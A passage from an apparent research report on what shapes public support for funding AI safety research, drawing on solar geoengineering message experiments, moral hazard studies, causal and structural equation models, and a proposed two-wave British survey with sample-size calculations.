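| Negative | 3.57 |
| Negative, plus benefits of science | 4.05 |
| Negative, plus politics in science | 3.54 |

The negative article lowered support by 0.85 points, while the positive article had no clear effect. Republicans, Democrats and independents reacted similarly.

The negative article doesn't seem to have been more extreme. In a pilot test, 102 people rated the two articles about equally effective and placed the positive one further from neutral. But the comparison has two weaknesses. People who read both articles always read the negative one last, so it was fresher in their minds. The negative article also combined dangers with disagreement among scientists, and either could have put readers off.

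The paper has two lists of group sizes, which disagree for three groups. An error in one list is a more likely explanation than swapped labels. If the labels were swapped, people who read the negative article with the paragraph on politics would have been almost as supportive as people who read only the definition.

Explaining the purpose of research raised support among people who read the negative article. Those who also read a paragraph about the benefits of science were 0.48 points more supportive than those who didn't, with a margin of error of about 0.34. The paragraph explained that research would help people decide whether to use solar geoengineering at all. It offset more than half of the drop in support the article had caused.

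The negative article described dangers of using the technology, not of studying it, but readers still became less willing to fund research. News about the dangers of AI could likewise reduce support for AI safety research, unless it makes clear that the research is meant to prevent those dangers.

### Five days later

For *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023) first analysed 71 American news articles from 2014 to 2022 to find out what readers were likely to see. The most common theme, found in 87% of the articles, was the risk of spreading particles in the atmosphere. They then ran a message experiment and went back to their respondents after five days, whereas most such experiments measure opinions within minutes.

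In October 2022 the researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 US adults to four groups. The control group read a neutral description. A second group also read about benefits, and a third about risks. The fourth read a more emotional message about risks that referred to *Hansel and Gretel*, "rogue actors" and oil companies seeking profits.

About 90% of respondents completed the second survey. Half of them read only a neutral reminder about the technology and a proposed balloon test. The table compares these people with those who had read neutral text both times. The outcome is support for US investment in research, measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

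| First message | Effect on the first day | Effect after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Risks | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| Risks, emotional version | −0.93 | −0.31 |

The plain message about risks had a large effect that disappeared within a week. About a third of the emotional message's effect remained.

Bolsen and colleagues conclude that the effect of the benefits message also disappeared, but the estimate barely changed. It stopped being statistically significant mainly because the second comparison included fewer people, which widened the margin of error from 0.21 to 0.32 points. We can't tell from these data whether the effect lasted or faded.

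The lasting effect of the emotional message is uncertain too. It is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers used, but not on a two-sided test, where chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.

The other half of the respondents provide a check. In the second survey they read that top American scientists recommended studying the technology. Among them, people who had first read the emotional message were only 0.08 points less supportive of research than people who had first read the neutral description. Averaging the two halves gives

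(0.31 + 0.08) / 2 ≈ 0.19,

or about a fifth of the original effect, with a margin of error of roughly 0.23. The scientists' recommendation may have undone the earlier message. But among people who had first read neutral text, it raised support by only 0.06 points, so the difference between the two halves could easily be due to chance.

A group campaigning for AI safety research could therefore overestimate its success several-fold if it measured support right after showing people a message. The experiment is less informative about months of news coverage, because people would see similar messages repeatedly. Repetition may help. People who read about the benefits and then, five days later, about the scientists' recommendation were 0.28 points more supportive of research than those who read neutral text both times. That is close to the sum of the two separate estimates, 0.20 and 0.06.

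### Universities, start-ups and messengers

In April 2022 the Silicon Valley start-up Make Sunsets released two balloons in Mexico to test solar geoengineering, without the government's permission. Mexico later banned such experiments. *Like diamonds in the sky?* (Baum, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) used this episode to test whether it matters who runs such experiments and where.

In April and May 2023 they surveyed 3,013 adults in Mexico, Britain and the United States. A control group read a plain description of the technology. Everyone else read one of eight invented news reports, which varied three things:

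- **Place:** Mexico or the United Kingdom.
- **Actor:** a university or a start-up.
- **Scale and purpose:** one balloon for research, or hundreds of balloons as a step towards selling the service.

Respondents then rated their support for developing and using the technology from 1 to 5. This measure is less closely related to research funding than the outcomes in the other two experiments.

The nine texts produced no clear differences in support. When the researchers looked at each feature separately, reports about universities led to 0.09 points more support than reports about start-ups, after adjusting for trust, climate beliefs and other characteristics. Place and scale made no clear difference.

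Even the 0.09 difference may be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a difference that large 4.3% of the time, and Baum and colleagues tested three features against two outcomes. If none of the features had any effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 5% would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. But the researchers had predicted that universities would do better, and British respondents also saw a slightly better balance of benefits and risks after reading about a university.

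The researchers expected Mexicans to object to tests in their own country, but Mexicans saw a better balance of benefits and risks when the test was in Mexico.

People may care who does research despite the small effects. Respondents read about one balloon test and then gave their opinion of the whole technology, which a single test gives little reason to change. When Buck and colleagues asked directly who should do the research, universities were more than twice as popular as private companies. A poll on AI safety research would probably find a stronger preference if it asked directly who should receive the money.

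The person delivering the message may matter more than the organisation it mentions. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, showed 2,123 American voters a series of messages about solar geoengineering. In this conjoint experiment, a computer randomly varied the speaker's party, the speaker's job (researcher or podcaster) and the argument, which let the team estimate the effect of each one.

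On a scale from 0 to 10, support was higher when the speaker belonged to the respondent's own party than when the speaker belonged to the other party (3.85 versus 3.48 among Republicans, and 5.95 versus 5.54 among Democrats). Whether the speaker was a researcher or a podcaster made no meaningful difference to support in either party, although Democrats trusted researchers slightly more.

These party effects are small on an 11-point scale, and much smaller than the existing gap of about 2 points between Republicans and Democrats. But they suggest that support for AI safety research could divide along party lines if only one party's politicians campaigned for it.

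### Moral hazard

Critics of solar geoengineering research fear that people may be less willing to cut emissions if they believe scientists are developing a remedy for climate change. This resembles what economists call moral hazard, in which protection against a loss encourages people to take more risk. For example, a shopkeeper insured against theft may be less careful about locking up.

Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, distinguish three versions of the moral hazard fear. People might make less effort themselves, they might expect others to make less effort, or politicians might move money and attention away from existing climate policies.

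In summer 2013 the researchers gave 610 British adults a factsheet about geoengineering, including methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The factsheet ended with a quotation from an invented scientist. One group read his warning that a "Plan B" would distract countries from cutting emissions. Another read his view that geoengineering was welcome because people could keep driving and flying. A control group read a neutral quotation.

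Respondents found the warning more convincing than the opposite argument. But climate change sceptics and people with "self-enhancing" values, such as wealth and status, were more likely to say that geoengineering made them less inclined to change their own behaviour.

This is weak evidence of moral hazard, because it relies on respondents' descriptions of their own motivation rather than observed changes in behaviour. Sceptics may already have had little intention of cutting their emissions. Someone who never planned to stop flying can agree that geoengineering makes him less inclined to stop, and still fly no more than before.

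Better tests compare support for emission cuts between people who have and haven't read about geoengineering, but their results conflict. In an American experiment by Raimi and colleagues, summarised by Bolsen and colleagues, presenting geoengineering as a major solution reduced support for climate policies among conservatives and moderates, but not among liberals. The experiment used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit).

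Other experiments found the reverse. Kahan and colleagues, who also ran the nanotechnology experiment, found that learning about geoengineering made American conservatives see climate change as more dangerous. Christine Merk and two colleagues found that Germans who learned about spreading particles in the atmosphere were willing to pay more to offset carbon emissions. People may reason that climate change must be serious if scientists are considering something so drastic.

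The conjoint experiment found very little effect in either direction. Magistro and colleagues varied whether the speaker described solar geoengineering as an addition to emission cuts, as a substitute for them, or as a moral hazard. Republicans' policy preferences hardly changed. Among Democrats, the share who wanted geoengineering without emission cuts was 5% when the speaker called it an addition and 7% when the speaker called it a substitute. Every respondent heard about geoengineering, so the experiment measured the effect of the argument rather than the effect of learning that the technology exists.

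The experiments suggest that moral hazard can occur but doesn't always. It seems most likely when people hear that geoengineering will solve most of the problem, and less likely when they hear about its risks and limits. None of the experiments tested whether politicians would cut other climate policies, which they could do even if public opinion stayed the same.

### Would safety research weaken support for limits on AI?

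The equivalent worry about AI is that funding safety research would reduce public support for limits, such as mandatory testing or a ban on more powerful systems. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

News of a large AI safety research programme could reduce support for slowing AI down by lowering perceived risk. In the AIMS survey, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk from AI was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down. If this association is causal and the news lowers perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, support would fall by about 0.1 standard deviations. But the news could also raise perceived risk, because people might take the spending as a sign that the danger is real. Learning about geoengineering raised perceived risk among conservatives in Kahan and colleagues' experiment.

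Ordinary people have less reason to use safety research as an excuse to avoid limits on AI than to use geoengineering as an excuse to avoid cutting emissions. Cutting emissions can mean higher bills and fewer flights, while AI companies would bear most of the direct cost of limits on AI. Research and limits can also depend on each other, since a government can't enforce safety tests that nobody has developed. The temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll would have needed research to show when it could end.

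The political version of moral hazard is more worrying, because AI companies have a strong interest in avoiding strict rules. A government could announce money for safety research instead of rules the companies oppose, and voters might accept it as a sign of action. Weaker rules could be reasonable if the research later made AI much safer. But the public would face more risk if the government weakened the rules as soon as it announced the money, years before anyone knew whether the research had worked.

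## A causal model of support, and a survey that could test it

Each study of AI or solar geoengineering covers only a few of the links between news, trust, beliefs and support. A causal diagram combines these links, making it easier to see where evidence is missing. An arrow in the diagram means that changing the first variable would change the second. Bollen and Pearl (2012) point out in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models* that omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it means the effect is exactly zero, while an arrow allows an effect of any other size.

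### The arrows and the evidence for them

The diagram starts with news about AI, which can affect how familiar people are with AI, how much they trust scientists, how dangerous they think AI is, and whether they expect safety research to work. Familiarity and trust can also affect the last two beliefs. Those two beliefs affect support for funding, and trust in scientists may also affect support directly.

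Some of the evidence comes from an experiment on science news in general. In *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science*, 4,497 people read randomly assigned stories. Stories about problems in science reduced trust in scientists, and those presenting science as broken or in crisis had the most extensive effects.

| From | To | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Familiarity | Assumed | People presumably learn about AI from the news |
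| News | Trust in scientists | Experiment | Stories about problems in science reduced trust |
| News | Perceived risk | Experiment | An article on AI's risks made people expect less good from AI |
| News | Belief that research works | Experiment | The same article weakened the belief that science overcomes problems |
| Familiarity | Perceived risk | Correlation | High scorers on an AI test saw more risk, but chatbot users were slightly less concerned |
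| Familiarity | Institutional trust | Correlation | People with more exposure to AI trusted governments and AI companies more |
| Institutional trust | Perceived risk | Correlation | People who trusted AI companies saw less risk |
| Institutional trust | Belief that research works | Assumed | People presumably expect better work from bodies they trust |
| Trust in scientists | Belief that research works | Assumed | The same reasoning applies to scientists |
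| Trust in scientists | Support for funding | Correlation | People who found AI scientists credible were more supportive of funding AI research in general |
| Belief that research works | Support for funding | Correlation | People who thought solar geoengineering would work were more supportive of funding it |
| Perceived risk | Support for funding | Assumed | Perceived risk predicts support for slowing or banning AI, which is a different outcome |

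All the experimental evidence is for arrows that start at news, the easiest variable to assign at random. No experiment has tested an arrow that ends at support for funding AI safety research. Experiments on solar geoengineering showed that news can change support for research funding, but not which beliefs mediated the effect.

A before-and-after comparison provides weaker evidence about perceived risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among 89 people who attended a lecture event at Harvard. The speakers may have persuaded them, but some may have given higher answers because they thought the organisers wanted them to. The audience also started with unusually high estimates, so other people might have reacted differently.

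Values, politics and education can affect almost every variable in the diagram, which makes them possible confounders for most of the arrows.

### One set of answers, two explanations

In this invented example, 500 of 1,000 people trust science. Of the 500 who do, 80% follow science news and 70% support funding AI safety research. Of the 500 who don't, 20% follow science news and 40% support the funding. Within each group, people who follow science news are as likely to support the funding as people who don't.

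| | Follow science news | Don't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust science | 400 people, 280 support funding | 100 people, 70 support funding |
| Don't trust science | 100 people, 40 support funding | 400 people, 160 support funding |
| Total support | 320 of 500, or 64% | 230 of 500, or 46% |

Suppose trust leads people to follow science news and also to support funding, while the news itself has no effect. Trust is then a confounder, and persuading more people to follow the news would not change support, despite the 18-point gap. If a researcher controlled for trust, which here means comparing only people who gave the same answer about it, the gap would disappear.

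Now suppose instead that following the news makes people trust science. Trust is then a mediator, and the effect of news has two steps. Of the followers, 80% trust science, compared with 20% of the others, so following the news raises trust by 60 points. Trust in turn raises support by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. The indirect effect is the first step, *a*, multiplied by the second, *b*:

*a* × *b* = 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18.

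The whole 18-point gap is now an effect of the news. But controlling for trust would still make the gap disappear, so a researcher who did that would wrongly conclude that news doesn't matter. The 1,000 people gave the same answers in both cases, so no analysis of those answers could show which explanation is right.

Bullock and colleagues' survey on slowing and banning AI has the same problem. The coefficient for trust in companies on support for bans was −0.11 before they added perceived risk to the model and 0.05 afterwards. If perceived risk is a mediator, the indirect effect is the difference, −0.16. Perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.59 on support for bans, so the first step must be

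*a* = −0.16 / 0.59 ≈ −0.27.

Each extra standard deviation of trust in companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less perceived risk, holding the other variables constant. The figure is the same in the results for slowing AI because the step from trust to perceived risk doesn't depend on the policy.

If trust in the companies makes people less afraid of AI, the final model hides the effect of trust on support for bans. If instead fear of AI makes people distrust the companies, perceived risk is a confounder, and 0.05 is the better estimate of that effect.

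### Six uses of AI in one model

In structural equation modeling, the researcher first draws the diagram. A computer then estimates the sizes of all the arrows at once, choosing the sizes that bring the correlations implied by the diagram as close as possible to those in the data. Fit statistics describe how much difference remains.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, used this method on a May 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults. Respondents came from an online platform with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region. The survey measured:

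- **Cultural values:** individualism (people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (groups should be more equal), general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology.
- **Perceived benefit:** whether AI would benefit the respondent, and whether it would benefit society.
- **Support:** whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government.

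Respondents answered the questions on benefit and support for AI in general and then for three of six uses: predicting crime, automating jobs, diagnosing disease, driving cars, personalising news and recommendations, and controlling weapons. They first read a short argument for and against each use.

The survey measured each cultural value with four questions. The model treats the four answers as imperfect signs of one underlying value, called a latent variable. Paths run from values and demographic characteristics to perceived benefit, and from all three to support. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that no paths run in the opposite direction.

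They fitted the full model to the answers about AI in general, then refitted it without some of the paths. In the table, a comparative fit index of 1 means a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The other columns show the variance explained in each kind of support.

| Model | Comparative fit index | Use | Careful management | Government regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paths | 0.903 | 47% | 24% | 20% |
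| No paths from values to benefit or support | 0.822 | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| No paths from benefit to support | 0.882 | 77% | 22% | 19% |

Removing the paths from values more than halved the variance the model explained in support for management and regulation, while removing the paths from perceived benefit hardly changed either figure. People's views on governing AI therefore seem to have been linked more to their values than to what they expected to gain from AI. Perceived benefit was much more closely linked to support for using AI.

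In the Annenberg surveys, perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of support for funding AI research in general. Support for AI safety research may be more like support for careful management. If so, convincing people that AI will benefit them would do little to increase it.

Older and more conservative respondents were less supportive of both using AI in general and regulating it, while respondents with higher incomes were more supportive of both. But older and more conservative respondents were more supportive of using AI to predict crime and control weapons. Support for safety research might also depend on the kind of AI that respondents have in mind.

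### Why a good fit doesn't settle the direction

In the table, removing the paths from benefit to support raised the variance explained in support for use from 47% to 77%, although removing predictors normally lowers it. This probably happened because perceived benefit and support for use are closely correlated. With no path between them, the model could account for that correlation only through the values, so the estimated paths from the values grew. The respondents' answers were the same in both models, so the figure depends partly on which paths the researchers included.

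The direction of the arrows is an assumption too. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues drew arrows from perceived benefit to support, but people could like AI first and then credit it with benefits. The researchers acknowledge that models with different arrows can imply the same correlations. They call their fit statistics circumstantial evidence and justify the model mainly by theory.

Three different diagrams fit the invented public equally well:

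- Trust affects both news use and support for funding.
- News use affects trust, which affects support for funding.
- Support for funding affects trust, which affects news use.

All three diagrams imply that followers and non-followers with the same level of trust are equally supportive, which is true of the invented public. A fourth diagram, in which news use and support both affect trust but have no other connection, does not fit the invented public. It implies that followers and non-followers are equally supportive overall, but 64% of followers and 46% of non-followers are supportive.

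Fit statistics can therefore rule out some diagrams but can't choose between equivalent ones. Chen and Pearl, in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, survey methods for identifying these equivalents, which would help researchers report what other explanations would fit their data equally well. A model with three variables and an arrow between each pair can't fail a test of fit, because it can reproduce any three correlations perfectly, whichever way the arrows point.

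Bollen and Pearl argue that structural equation models start from causal assumptions and are not meant to turn correlations into causes. Researchers supply these assumptions, then use the model to work out what would follow if they were true. Passing a test makes the assumptions more credible but doesn't prove them.

An arrow in a causal model could easily point the other way. For example, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses a mediation model to explore whether worsening road safety makes people more favourable to AI drivers. It might, but people who already like self-driving cars might also notice more bad driving by humans.

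### What imprecise questions do to the results

Answers to survey questions vary for reasons that have nothing to do with what people think, such as misreading or mood. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that reflects real differences between people. Suppose that each extra point of trust really goes with 0.30 more points of support, but the measure of trust has a reliability of 0.6. If the errors are random and trust is the only predictor, the slope in the data will be

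0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18.

Standardised coefficients shrink less, because they are multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Under the same conditions, a coefficient of 0.30 would appear as 0.23.

Imprecise measurement can make one predictor look weaker than another. Bullock and colleagues estimate reliability from how closely the answers to related questions agree. Their estimate is 0.88 for perceived risk but 0.64 for trust in government, so the comparison favored perceived risk. This difference in reliability is probably too small to explain why perceived risk's coefficient for slowing AI was three times as large (0.49 against 0.16).

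When a survey measures a confounder imprecisely, the error can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose trust in science is the confounder in the invented public, and the survey records it incorrectly for one person in five, at random. Among people recorded as trusting science, 68% of news followers and 55% of the others would support funding. Among people recorded as not trusting it, 55% of news followers and 42% of the others would. A researcher who controlled for recorded trust would still find a 13-point gap and might attribute it to the news, which has no effect in this example.

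Asking several questions about the same thing reduces the problem. If one question has a reliability of 0.6, the average of four equally reliable questions has a reliability of 0.86, provided their errors are independent. The slope of 0.30 would then appear as 0.26. Unlike ordinary regression, structural equation models with latent variables can also correct for this kind of error.

### A survey about funding safety research

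A survey about funding AI safety research could test several of the missing arrows in the causal model. Researchers ran a similar experiment in June 2026, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with 12 combinations of videos and other information. Its listed main outcomes include AI regulation, redistribution and taxes on capital, but not research funding.

The survey proposed here would interview a probability sample of British adults twice. The first interview would ask about values and politics, then familiarity and trust, before respondents had read anything that might change their answers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured values before mentioning AI for the same reason.

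The main questions would be:

1. **Self-rated familiarity.** "How much have you heard about research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm?" (Nothing, a little, a fair amount, a lot.)
2. **Use.** "In the past month, how often have you used an AI chatbot?" (Never, once or twice, weekly, daily.)
3. **Tested familiarity.** "Is each statement true or false, or don't you know? Chatbots learn from large amounts of text. An AI system connected to the internet never makes things up. The British government has an institute that tests AI systems."
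4. **Trust in competence.** "How confident are you that each of these could do good research on AI safety? University scientists. AI companies. The government's AI Security Institute." (0 to 10 for each, or don't know.)
5. **Trust in motives.** "How confident are you that each of them would tell the public about a serious danger?" (The same list and scale.)
6. **Perceived risk.** "How likely is it that AI will cause serious harm to people in Britain in the next ten years?" (0% to 100%, or don't know.)
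7. **Belief that research works.** "If the government paid for more research on AI safety, how much of that danger would the research remove?" (None, a little, about half, most, nearly all, don't know.)
8. **Funding for AI development.** "Would you support or oppose the government spending more on research to make AI systems more capable?" (Support, oppose, don't know.)
9. **Funding for AI safety research.** "Would you support or oppose the government spending more on research to keep AI systems from causing serious harm?" (Support, oppose, don't know.)

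The knowledge test avoids statements about AI's dangers, so people shouldn't score higher just for being worried. The items should also vary in difficulty. In Eom and colleagues' American survey, 68% knew that AI connected to the internet can still make things up, so the second statement would probably distinguish reasonably well between people who know more and less about AI. The full test would need more than three items to be reliable.

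All respondents would rate their trust in the same bodies, and the analysis would use those ratings. The published trust regression from the 2018 US survey may not have done this. Separate ratings for each body matter because the link between trust and support may depend on who funds the research. In Eom and colleagues' survey, the gap in support between people with high and low regard for science was 30 points for federal funding of AI research but 22 points for industry funding.

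The survey would ask the two funding questions in random order. Comparing people's first answers would show whether the public prefers one kind of research, without influence from the other question. Each person's two answers together would identify those who support one kind but oppose the other.

A random half of respondents would see an extra sentence in both funding questions: "This would cost £60 million a year, or about £1 in tax for each adult." The £60 million is the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget. This would test only whether mentioning a realistic cost changes the answer, whereas contingent valuation estimates how much people are willing to pay.

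Separately, a random half of respondents would read a short news report after the trust questions. It would describe researchers who found that a new AI system could help criminals break into hospital computers and fixed the fault before the system's release. The other half would read a report of the same length about a subject unrelated to AI, so that if the survey team dropped people who skimmed, it could apply the same rule to both groups.

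Random assignment would show whether the report changed perceived risk, belief that research works and support for funding. It would not show that changes in the two beliefs caused the change in support, because the experiment would randomize only who read the report. Someone whose belief in research rose might have become more supportive for another reason. To test whether belief in research affects support, a later experiment could compare reports on the same fault in which the researchers either succeeded or failed to fix it. This test would be imperfect, because reading about a failure would probably raise perceived risk as well as lower belief that research works.

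The second interview would take place four weeks later and repeat the questions on trust, risk, belief and funding, without a new message. The delay needs to be fairly long. Pacific Standard's *Positive News Coverage Bolsters Support for Science* describes a rise in Americans' confidence in science during news coverage of the Zika virus. The rise disappeared after two weeks, although public interest in the virus remained intense for another four weeks.

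Interviewing the same people twice would also help determine the direction of some arrows in the model, but a confounder such as political values could still affect their answers in both interviews.

### How many people the survey needs

The survey should be large enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two versions, for example 50% support without the tax cost and 45% with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the true difference is 5 points, they would detect it in 80% of such surveys. For a share *p* near one half and a difference *d*, the number of people needed for each version is

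*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

= 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 1,570 people per version, a difference of about 3.5 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true difference is 5 points, the measured difference would fall below 3.5 by chance in about one survey in five.

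The survey could test both the message and the tax cost on the same 3,140 people. A computer would give each person a 50% chance of seeing the message and, independently, a 50% chance of seeing the cost. It would also randomize the order of the two funding questions. This sample is large enough to test each feature on its own, but detecting an equally large drop in the message's effect when people see the cost would take about four times as many people.

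Some people won't return for the second interview. If 70% return, the researchers would need about 4,490 people at the start to have 3,140 at the end. Weighting the answers would usually raise the number needed at the start.

Even this sample might be too small for the second interview, because the effect of a message can fade. If the effect halved to 2.5 points, the survey would need four times as many people, about 6,280 per version. With 1,570 per version, it would detect a 2.5-point effect less than a third of the time, so a statistically insignificant result after four weeks wouldn't show that the effect had gone.
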